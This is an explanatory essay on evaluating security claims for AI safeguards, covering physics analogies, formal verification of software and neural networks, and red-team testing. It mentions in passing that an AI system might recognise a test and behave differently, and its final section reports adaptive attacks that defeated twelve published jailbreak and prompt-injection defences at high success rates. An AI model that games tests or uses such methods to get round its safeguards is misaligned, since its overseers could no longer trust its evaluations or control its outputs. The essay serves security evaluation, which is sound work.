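A language model's next-word probabilities add up to 1 for every input, apart from rounding errors, because the formula divides each term by the total. No attacker's prompt can change this. But the probabilities would still add up to 1 if the model gave 99% probability to the next word of a recipe for poison. A conserved quantity is useful as a safeguard only if every harmful output would change it.

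A low-energy state is stable, but someone would still have to show that it is safe. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network for storing memories and defined an "energy" that can never rise as the network updates one unit at a time, provided that the connections are symmetric. This theorem guarantees that the network will settle, but not that it will settle on the right memory. Sometimes it settles on a pattern that nobody stored.

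In other cases, no theorem supports the use of the borrowed word. *llmosafe*, a software library for checking text, has an "entropy gauge", which it likens to a temperature gauge. The gauge takes a classifier's estimate p that a text is dangerous and calculates 4p(1 − p), scaled so that the highest value is 65,535. The library's example code halts above 50,000, when p is between about 26% and 74%. If the classifier wrongly puts p at 2% for a dangerous text, the gauge shows only about 5,100. The gauge is a reasonable way to find cases where the classifier is unsure, and the documentation describes it as a measure of uncertainty. But the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system never decreases, doesn't apply to this number, and an attacker can lower it by misleading the classifier.

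Sometimes a developer announces a new law of nature. *Substrate-Based Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that an agent's autonomy must never exceed the stability of its environment, and calls this "a law of nature—for the digital world". The post then describes a hypothetical network that enforces the rule by shrinking the agent's permissions as risk increases. The rule might be a good policy, but a law of nature needs no enforcement. The network would be another piece of software that attackers could study.

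### Using a law as a premise

A physical law properly supports a security claim when the claim is derived from the law and a description of the system. If the law is true, the description is accurate and the mathematics is correct, the claim must be true.

The standard example concerns guessing an encryption key by trying every possibility. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, however good the technology. The minimum is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. From this, anyone can calculate the least energy that the search could take:

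1. Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing a bit therefore costs at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules.
2. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 1.16 × 10^77. If a computer erases at least one bit for each value it tries, it needs at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules to try them all.
3. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would take its entire output for more than 2.7 × 10^22 years.

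The Sun has about five billion years left in its present phase, so the attacker would need all the remaining output of about five trillion Suns. Better chips could not change this for a computer of the kind described. On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through the search, but halving the figure makes no practical difference.

For a 128-bit key, the same calculation gives only about 270 terawatt-hours, less than 1% of the electricity the world generates in a year. Nobody can carry out this search at present, because real computers use vastly more energy per key than Landauer's minimum. But thermodynamics alone doesn't rule the search out, so a vendor who says that physics protects all modern encryption from guessing is confusing an engineering limit with a physical one.

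The bound also depends on the temperature and the type of computer. Working at 3 kelvin instead of 300 would reduce the minimum energy by a factor of 100, but searching for a 256-bit key would still be hopeless. More importantly, Landauer's principle applies to steps that erase information, so a computer that could run every step backwards would in principle avoid this minimum. Nobody has built one that could search for keys on this scale. Quantum computers work mostly in reversible steps, and Grover's algorithm could search 2^256 keys in roughly 2^128 steps. The bound therefore supports only the claim that no ordinary, irreversible computer can try every 256-bit key.

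Even that statement covers only one kind of attack. A thief who copies the key from an employee's laptop uses hardly any energy. An attacker also doesn't have to try every key if the cipher has a mathematical weakness. For example, the old cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, more than there are 88-bit keys. Newspaper readers still solve it as a puzzle, because some letters are much more common than others and this helps them work out the substitutions.

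In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", that there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected. They are withholding their methods and did not name the algorithms, so readers can't tell from the statement how much easier an attack has become or for which keys. Landauer's bound still holds, but it could not have revealed these weaknesses because it has nothing to do with the mathematics of any particular cipher.

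The companies also explained that cryptographic systems earn confidence "by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The security of the operators' override in KAIROS likewise depends on mathematics that people have tested but may not have proved, and on operators keeping their credentials safe.

### A true law and the wrong detector

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key, and its security comes directly from physics. In the best-known version, the sender encodes each bit in a single particle of light, choosing at random between two kinds of encoding. The receiver measures each particle, also choosing at random between the two kinds. Afterwards they announce their choices but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which their choices matched.

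An eavesdropper doesn't know which property of each particle to measure, and a wrong choice disturbs the particle. If the eavesdropper measures every particle and sends on a replacement, half of the guesses will be wrong. Each wrong guess gives the receiver a random bit, so about a quarter of the bits that the sender and receiver keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of these bits, the chance of seeing no disagreement is 0.75^100, or less than one in a trillion. When they do see disagreements, they can discard the key and start again. The argument doesn't depend on the eavesdropper's computing power, which is an advantage over ordinary cryptography.

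In 2010, Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues reported in *Hacking Commercial Quantum Cryptography Systems by Tailored Bright Illumination* that they had defeated this protection in two commercial systems. They could control the receivers' detectors from outside, which would let an eavesdropper obtain the whole key unnoticed. The attack did not violate quantum mechanics. The real detectors behaved differently from the idealised ones in the security proof under conditions the proof did not cover, so the proof was still correct for idealised detectors but did not apply to the systems customers had bought.

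Manufacturers can fix the detectors, which blocks the known attack. Theorists developed a more general solution called device-independent protocols, whose proofs do not need to describe how the detectors work. The two users treat their equipment as sealed boxes and check how strongly the boxes' results correlate. In a standard test, boxes that follow instructions fixed in advance can score at most 2, while quantum devices can reach about 2.83. A score well above 2 limits how much anyone else can know about the results, regardless of who built the boxes.

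Device-independent protocols still depend on the boxes not secretly transmitting their results to the eavesdropper, the users choosing their settings at random, and the ordinary computers that process the key being trustworthy. But they rely on fewer assumptions than earlier protocols, and they no longer rely on the one that failed in 2010. A developer who bases an AI safeguard on physics could aim for similar progress by listing the assumptions about the equipment that the argument depends on and replacing as many as possible with tests that customers can run.

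### The case for proof and hardware limits

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give a more careful reason for bringing physics into AI safety in *Provably safe systems*. They consider an adversary far more intelligent than the people trying to contain it. Such an adversary could find weaknesses that every tester had missed and manipulate the evidence that people use to judge whether a system is safe. But no amount of intelligence makes it possible to prove a false theorem or do something physically impossible. They conclude that safeguards against such an adversary should rest on mathematical proof and be built into hardware that will not act without such a proof.

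In their design, people write a specification, and an AI produces a program together with a proof that the program meets it. A simple checker then verifies the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a complete checker can be about 300 lines long. Chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines would run only programs with valid proofs. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" here means that the harm is impossible under the laws of physics.

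This argument is much better than the comparison with gravity because it specifies what would make a bypass impossible. It also shows why testing may not be enough if attackers become much more capable than testers. Other researchers dispute how many real dangers anyone can specify and prove things about.

Tegmark and Omohundro say that their hardware could no more run a forbidden program than the universe could contain a perpetual motion machine. As with the quantum detectors, this is true only if the physical chip matches the mathematical description in the proof. They recognize this problem, and their list of open challenges includes bounding the errors in mathematical models of hardware, building reliable sensors, and proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They also cite an attack in which someone hides a tiny extra component in a chip that later gives them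 access.

Vendors of existing products should be careful about using this argument. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that the programs with proofs would generally not be neural networks, whose workings looked "far too messy" to verify easily. The language model and the learned filter in the example system are both neural networks, so the paper provides no evidence that this system is safe, and its reasoning favors a different design.

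Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes a more modest proposal. He suggests hardware bounds on a robot's speed, force and reach that apply whatever its software does. He compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds to the electric current regardless of anyone's intentions. The work is still conceptual, and one of its future goals is to find out which limits engineers can verify on real robots. But such a limit could support a real derivation from physical law.

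A 50-kilogram delivery cart starts from rest on a level floor. Its power supply can deliver at most 200 watts, and no energy is stored anywhere else. After two seconds the cart has received at most 400 joules. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so the cart cannot be moving faster than 4 metres per second. This argument actually uses conservation of energy as a premise, and its conclusion holds even if an attacker has replaced all of the cart's software. It fails if the floor slopes, someone pushes the cart, or the power supply delivers more than 200 watts, but an inspector can check for all of these. The conclusion limits only the cart's speed, so it doesn't rule out other harms, such as the cart slowly blocking a fire exit.

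Physical limits help less when the danger is information. Suppose the example system's vendor stores the model's parameters in a 60-gigabyte file, on a computer whose only outgoing connection can carry one megabit per second. Copying the file out would take more than five days, which gives the vendor some time to notice, although an attacker might shorten this by compressing the file. Sending a dangerous recipe of 2,000 characters would take less than a fiftieth of a second. A connection slow enough to block the recipe would also block the assistant's ordinary replies.

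### Questions for the vendor

Suppose the brochure for the example system now says that the filter minimises "harm entropy", so the laws of thermodynamics prevent harmful text from getting out. A customer doesn't need a physics degree to examine this. Four questions will usually be enough:

1. Which physical quantity does the law govern?
2. How does the vendor measure that quantity in this system?
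3. Under what conditions does the law apply, and does the system meet them?
4. Which attacks does the law make impossible?

For the cart, the answers are energy, a measurement of the power supply, a level floor with no outside push or stored energy, and any attack on the software that aims to exceed 4 metres per second within two seconds. Someone could check each answer and disprove the claim by finding a cart that meets the conditions and goes faster.

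The filter's vendor would probably have to say that "harm entropy" is a score the filter calculates from each message. The laws of thermodynamics don't apply to such a score. The computer does obey the second law, but it would also obey it while sending harmful text, so the law rules out none of the attacks the customer is worried about. The vendor may still have good test results for the filter, but the brochure's appeal to physics doesn't make them any stronger.

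## Reading a formal proof: what it covers and what it assumes

Suppose the vendor of the example system drops the appeal to thermodynamics and tells customers that the assistant is "formally verified". This could be a much stronger claim, because a formal proof can cover every possible input, including inputs nobody has thought of. But the customer still has to find out what the vendor has proved.

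Every such proof concerns a set of inputs X, a mathematical model M of the system, and a specification S, which is the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. The theorem has this form:

for every input x in X, what M does with x satisfies S

For the tool-call program, X could be all strings of text, M a mathematical description of the program's code, and S the rule that a call goes through only if the tool's name is on the list. The proof might take a few lines. The code compares the name with each entry and passes the call only if it finds an exact match, so an unlisted name can't get through, however long or strange it is. A proof checker can confirm every step.

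### Four places to look for gaps

Even if the proof is correct, an unwanted tool call may still get through. There are four places to look for the reason:

1. The specification may leave out something the customer cares about. The rule about names, for instance, doesn't cover the content of emails.
2. The model of the system and its surroundings may be wrong. Suppose M treats each name as belonging to one tool for ever. If an administrator later gives the name "calendar" to different software, the theorem is still true of M, but the program will let the new software run.
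3. The proof relies on parts that nobody has proved correct. Other software unpacks each request and gives the tool's name to the program, and the processor has to carry out the program's instructions properly.
4. The proved version may not match the deployed one. The vendor may have proved version 1.3 and shipped version 1.4.

A proof checker won't find any of these gaps, because none of them is a mistake in the proof. The best evidence about how much they matter comes from ordinary software.

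### What the seL4 proofs leave open

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what an abstract specification says. They assumed that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. For some processors the proof now extends to the binary code, the instructions that the processor actually runs, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's page on its proofs, the results also rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows.

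The developers list the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Together with their other notes, the list covers all four gaps.

| Gap | What remains open in seL4 |
|---|---|
| Specification | Users may expect behaviour that the proved properties don't include |
| Model | The proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes |
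| Unproved parts | About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of some hardware, and any device that can write directly to memory |
| Match | Some properties hold only for certain processors and settings, so users have to check their own configuration |

The developers also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The proofs therefore don't cover an attacker who can open the computer and alter its chips, even if they cover hostile programs running on it.

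The list of assumptions is a strength of the project because a reviewer can concentrate on a few small items instead of reading thousands of lines of code. seL4's developers say that anyone worried about the proof should examine these items before the proof checker. They also warn that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world", since a cosmic ray can change a computer's memory.

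Few products come with such a list, and many are called "verified" on the basis of much less. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the word can mean anything from a check that a program never divides by zero to a proof that all its behaviour matches a specification. Even a build of seL4 that counts as verified contains some code without a proof. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, explains that the verification tools process parts of the start-up code that nobody has proved anything about.

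### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that already had machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which is hard to do correctly when messages go missing or machines crash. The team spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with simulated network and disk faults.

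The team found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", a thin layer of code that connects the proved parts to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two of these could have led the tools to approve incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. The team found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although it had searched for them specifically.

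One of the Chapar bugs shows how a system can fail even when its proof is correct. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent messages in a way that sometimes loses or duplicates them. When a second copy of an old update arrived, the server applied it again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code could crash a server when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function used up part of the server's memory, and the proof didn't take memory limits into account.

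IronFleet's software recognised duplicate requests and carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they already knew this and didn't think their specification had guaranteed the feature. A customer who assumed that "verified" covered duplicate requests would have been wrong without any mistake in the proof.

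Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to show how often each kind of gap occurs. The team concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed problems elsewhere. It also couldn't show how often a company deploys something other than what it proved. The absence of protocol bugs is still impressive, because the team found many in even mature unverified systems. The proofs seem to have removed the errors they covered and left others at the edges of what was proved, often in a few hundred lines of code. Testers with limited time should therefore start there. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these areas that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the tool-call program, that would mean testing the software that unpacks requests and the connection to each tool.

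### Can a proof be about a machine at all?

Some critics think the gap between a proof and a physical computer is a reason to reject program verification altogether. The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known version of this argument in *Program Verification* (1988). His target was a statement by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be worked out from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning". Fetzer argued as follows:

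1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience, which never provides certainty.
3. So no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Ten computer scientists replied in a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since researchers in the field didn't claim an absolute guarantee about hardware and had often written about the limits of proofs. Fetzer answered that Hoare, at least, had made such a claim. He denied having called verification useless, but said nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance.

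Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, describes a reply to Fetzer by Bevier, Smith and Young, who argued that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They saw verification as a way to make very accurate predictions, as in any physical science.

Barwise's own answer is the most useful for judging a vendor's claim. All applied mathematics consists of theorems about a model, and engineers use them successfully when they have good evidence that the model fits. He called the mistake of confusing the model with the thing itself the "Fallacy of Identification". On this view, a proof can justify the claim that no unlisted tool call will run if the processor, the compiler and the surrounding software behave as described, though Fetzer is right that it can't justify the unconditional claim "nobody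 can bypass this product". The customer still needs ordinary evidence that the hardware and software do behave as described. There is usually plenty of it for computer chips, but the quantum receivers that failed in 2010 are a reason not to take it for granted.

### What verifiers can prove about trained networks

So far the proofs have concerned written software. The example system's filter is a trained network, and engineers can describe it exactly too, as a long series of multiplications, additions and simple functions. One difficulty is finding a specification. The property that researchers study most is local robustness. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an input x₀ whose correct class is c:

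for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, the network assigns x to class c

The double bars denote the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest change the claim allows. For a photograph of a cat, the claim might be that the network still answers "cat" if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 1%. The claim covers infinitely many pictures, so testers can't try them all. It doesn't cover a different photograph of the same cat.

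Verifiers usually calculate limits on the network's output layer by layer, and small overestimates can add up. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds these to get 2x₁, which must lie between −2 and 2. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each number calculates a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for their sum. If the specification requires the sum to stay below 3, the claim is true, but this verifier can't prove it and returns "unknown".

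An incomplete verifier may fail to confirm a true claim, though it never approves a false one. A complete verifier avoids this failure by dividing the problem into smaller cases until it can settle each one. For networks built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, the problem is NP-complete, so the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Memory also limits which networks can be checked. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units, whose weights take up about 4 gigabytes. The check needed almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor, or about half that on each of two. They also completed a proof for an image classifier from a 2024 verification competition, built for a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories. But when they used their most memory-saving method on a network with six layers of 256 units, the calculated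 bounds widened by more than 700 in each direction, which left them correct but much less informative.

Verifiers also work on controllers with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For these controllers, engineers can state useful rules about quantities like distance and speed. Language models are far larger and have no such inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He added that a proof may not apply to the real network if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact.

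Researchers can prove narrower statements about parts of a language model. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a network about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani proved that a circuit with three connections makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to the numbers just before the output don't alter the choice.

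To make the proof possible, Somani first replaced some of the network's learned parts with a short written program. The paper states that the verified object is "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model". The proof also uses exact arithmetic, whereas the running network rounds its numbers. A very similar task with brackets needed all 144 of the network's attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. The proof is a real advance in explaining networks, but it covers quotation marks in 1,280 prompts, which is far narrower than harmful text in general.

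### Why text has no natural "small change"

Local robustness makes sense for pictures because a picture of a cat still shows a cat when it is made slightly brighter. Text consists of separate words or word fragments, so the word "poison" can't be changed by 1% the way a picture's brightness can.

If a verifier instead counts changed words, the count won't reliably measure how much the meaning has changed. Removing "not" from "do not give the dog chocolate" reverses the advice, while translating the sentence into Finnish changes every word and keeps the meaning. A specification that covers all texts within one word of a harmful request would therefore include some harmless texts and leave out most ways of making the same request. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) describe finding a meaningful and manageable neighbourhood around a text as an open problem.

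A proof that covered every text up to some length would not need neighbourhoods, but there are far too many texts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them all. They are also sceptical of limiting how sharply the whole network's output can change in response to its input. Such limits apply to the numbers that represent words, not to the texts themselves. The guarantees weaken with each layer, and the restriction makes it harder for the model to pick out the few words that matter. Agarwal and colleagues propose translating models into a simpler type of machine that is easier to analyse, but so far their translation is approximate and covers only a one-layer model.

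### Drawing a box around harmful prompts

Kezins and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with text by checking only the last step of a filter. A filter of this kind first converts a text into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, called its representation. The last step multiplies each number by a weight w_i, adds a constant b, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

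If the score is above a threshold, the filter blocks the text. The method for checking this step has four stages:

1. Run many known harmful prompts through the filter and collect their representations.
2. Draw the smallest box that contains all of them, so that each x_i lies between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. (The team first rotates the axes to make the box fit more tightly.)
3. Calculate the lowest possible total in the box: z_min = sum of min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.
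4. If σ(z_min) is above the threshold, the filter blocks every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains a "safety hole", a point that the filter lets through.

The formula works because each x_i contributes separately to the total, z. Each contribution is smallest at the lower limit of x_i if its weight is positive, and at the upper limit if its weight is negative. The total is therefore lowest at a corner of the box, which a computer can find without searching. The score is lowest at the same corner because it always rises with z.

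For example, a filter might score representations made of two numbers, using weights (2, −1), b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5. If the representations of three known harmful prompts are (1, 0), (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 1), the smallest box around them runs from 1 to 2 in the first number and from 0 to 1 in the second. Its worst corner is (1, 1), where z_min = 2 − 1 = 1 and the score is 0.73. This is above the threshold, so the filter passes the check for this box.

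Suppose a tester adds a fourth harmful prompt at (0.2, 0). The filter gives it a total of 0.4 and a score of 0.60, so it blocks the prompt. But the first side of the box now runs from 0.2 to 2, and the worst corner is (0.2, 1). There z_min = 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and the score is only 0.35. The same filter now fails certification, even though it blocks all four known prompts and there may be no text whose representation is near that corner. A vendor could also make a failing filter pass by drawing a smaller box. How meaningful the certificate is therefore depends on the box, which is part of the specification.

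Kezins and colleagues trained three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around 10,000 examples of toxic text. They tried one large box and several smaller ones, with two thresholds. All three filters had safety holes in every configuration.

The formal result adds little to a much simpler one. The team also checked the scores of the 10,000 examples themselves and found some that the filters would let through. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. The single large box contains all the examples, so it was bound to contain a safety hole. Running the filters on the examples would have been enough to show this, and unlike a corner of a box, each example is an actual text. The larger set was useful because the Llama filter had caught all 100 harmful examples in an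 earlier test.

A successful certificate would also have had limited value. When the team built the Llama box from 9,900 of the examples, it contained only 23% of the remaining harmful ones, so most new toxic text would fall outside it. The method doesn't check the large network that produces the representations, and it provides no certificate for harms missing from the examples, such as help with weapons.

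The team also tried a probabilistic model of harmful text, which treats its representations as a few bell-shaped clouds, and calculated what share of the clouds the filter would block. The share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but in the team's test this setting also blocked 59 of 100 harmless texts. The shares are averages over the fitted clouds, so they don't measure how often a filter would stop an attacker who looks for inputs it misses.

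### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think proofs could still protect people from AI systems that nobody can verify directly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking what the AI's actions would do instead of what happens inside the network. This approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish that a harm can't happen or that its probability stays below some limit.

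Proponents of formal proof argue mainly that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. They point out that testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also depend on the assumption that future conditions will resemble past ones. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million safe miles and then become less safe because people start driving more aggressively around it. An AI system might even recognise a test and behave differently during it.

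Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to model the world. Engineers verified some of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail. Modelling a biological threat would be much harder. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022 a leading research team could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Nobody has the detailed measurements of a body needed to start such a simulation.

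He also asked how a customer could know that the machine described in a proof is the machine on the table. A customer using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Hatfield-Dodds similarly complained that the world model only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the model is accurate enough. He would rather ask directly which threats matter and why the system would resist them.

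*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, argues that a world model can be deliberately cautious instead of exact, allowing for everything that might really happen and some things that can't. If such a model shows that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, engineers don't need to know the exact temperature. Similarly, a checker could screen a virus without simulating a human body. It could compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. The checker would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback the co-author accepts.

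This is a good answer to the demand for perfect simulation, but somebody still has to show, with evidence about the world, that the cautious model includes every dangerous possibility. The proposed check also has a narrower specification than the one Dickson was discussing. He had mentioned that someone might insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, without a virus entering through the cell's surface.

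One further proposed protection is a monitor that compares the system's surroundings with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup when they differ. It can help only if it detects the difference in time. Another is to use cryptographic methods to link a proof to a particular system, but that link depends on hardware that nobody has altered.

The two sides disagree less about products like the example system. The reply recommends the approach for things that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. For chatbots, it says, "formally specifying safety seems intractable in this context". A vendor can't cite the proposal as evidence that a language model or its text filter is safe, since one of the proposal's defenders doesn't expect it to work for chatbots.

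### What cheaper proofs would fix

The main practical objection to proving ordinary software correct has been the labour it takes. The same reply describes projects such as seL4 as highly labour-intensive but predicts that AI will change this. It notes that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs. The critics largely accept this part of the argument. Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proving, and Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, although he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

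If an AI system could prove any true statement about a program with almost no effort, the biggest gain would be in the parts that are now left unproved. Eleven of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in or around the shim layer, and many developers stop before that layer because extending the proof takes too much work. seL4's developers think it is possible in principle to prove the remaining assembly and start-up code as well. With such an AI system, the vendor of the example system could cover the software that unpacks requests along with the program that checks names.

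If proofs took little effort to produce, it would also be easier to keep the proved and deployed versions the same, because the vendor could prove each update before releasing it instead of relying on a proof of last year's code. The customer would still need a way to confirm which version is running, such as a fingerprint of the program file from a source that the vendor's attackers can't control.

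AI systems would help less with modelling the surroundings. They could prove things about a more detailed model, but no proof can establish that real networks, chips and people match it. Dickson expects modelling and specification to remain the hard part, and thinks AI won't help much with them until it is far more capable. The reply is more hopeful, suggesting that AI assistants could propose parts of a model or find surprising cases that reveal a mistake, while people check the result.

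Some learned components may avoid the problem. In his talk, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic method extracted the algorithm and wrote it as ordinary code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. He called this a toy example. The approach works here because everyone agrees on what addition is, but a text filter would still lack a specification.

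Making proofs easier to produce does the least, on its own, to fix a wrong specification, since it becomes just as easy to prove the wrong thing. But it also makes it easier to look for omissions. Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking a program to see whether verification fails. It should have failed when they changed seven lines of IronFleet, but it didn't. A customer can ask the vendor of the tool-call program to remove the comparison with the list, run the verification again, and show that it now fails.

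## Judging a red-team exercise

The vendor of the example system can prove things about its tool-call program but has to rely on tests for the learned filter. Suppose it hires a red team (people or programs that test a safeguard by trying to defeat it) and reports that the filter stopped 1,994 of 2,000 attacks. The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have defeated the safeguard, is 0.3%. If the 2,000 attacks were old ones that the filter's makers had trained it to recognise, the rate might be this low even if any determined customer could get past the filter in an afternoon.

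Test results are a good guide to real attacks only if the testers resemble the real attackers. They should know how the safeguard works, adapt their attacks to it, have a stated budget, and test the whole system that customers will use.

### Attackers who know the design

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle because a design is hard to keep secret when employees change jobs, documents leak, and customers take products apart. Someone who loses a key can also replace it in minutes, but replacing a design that thousands of customers already use may take years.

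The example system's filter has no key, so if an attacker works out which messages it misses, the vendor has to retrain the filter or add something to it rather than just change a password. The only secret protecting the filter is its design, and Kerckhoffs advised against relying on that kind of secret.

Secrecy can still slow attackers down, but a vendor can't know how long the design will stay secret. If the testers had the full design and still failed, their result is still useful after the design leaks. Sharing the design also saves money, because the vendor can tell testers at the start what a real attacker might spend months discovering.

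### Static tests, automated search and human experts

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the safeguard under test. It takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. It also helps compare versions of a product, since a new filter that misses attacks the old one caught has probably got worse. But the attacks are often public, so developers may have trained the safeguard on them or on very similar ones. Real attackers can also try something else when a known attack fails.

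An adaptive attacker knows the safeguard's design and changes the attack in response to it. The attacker can be a program that receives a score for how close each attempt came and uses it to choose the next one. Such a program can run overnight, but it optimizes for the score, so it may find attempts that score well without defeating the safeguard.

Human experts can notice an odd reply and follow it up even if nobody has written a scoring rule for it. But they are expensive and vary in skill. A second team might get quite different results, which makes it hard to compare products.

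### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The most direct comparison of these methods is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported new attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to do something its developer forbids. Others are meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads for a user. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

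| Family | How the defence works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds text to the model's input to keep it on its proper task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% and 98% with two methods |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
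| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The team tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, in which a model uses tools to carry out office tasks. The benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks from this benchmark, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The defences had not weakened, so the higher success rates were due to much stronger attacks.

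The two results for MELON give a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but most attacks succeeded anyway.

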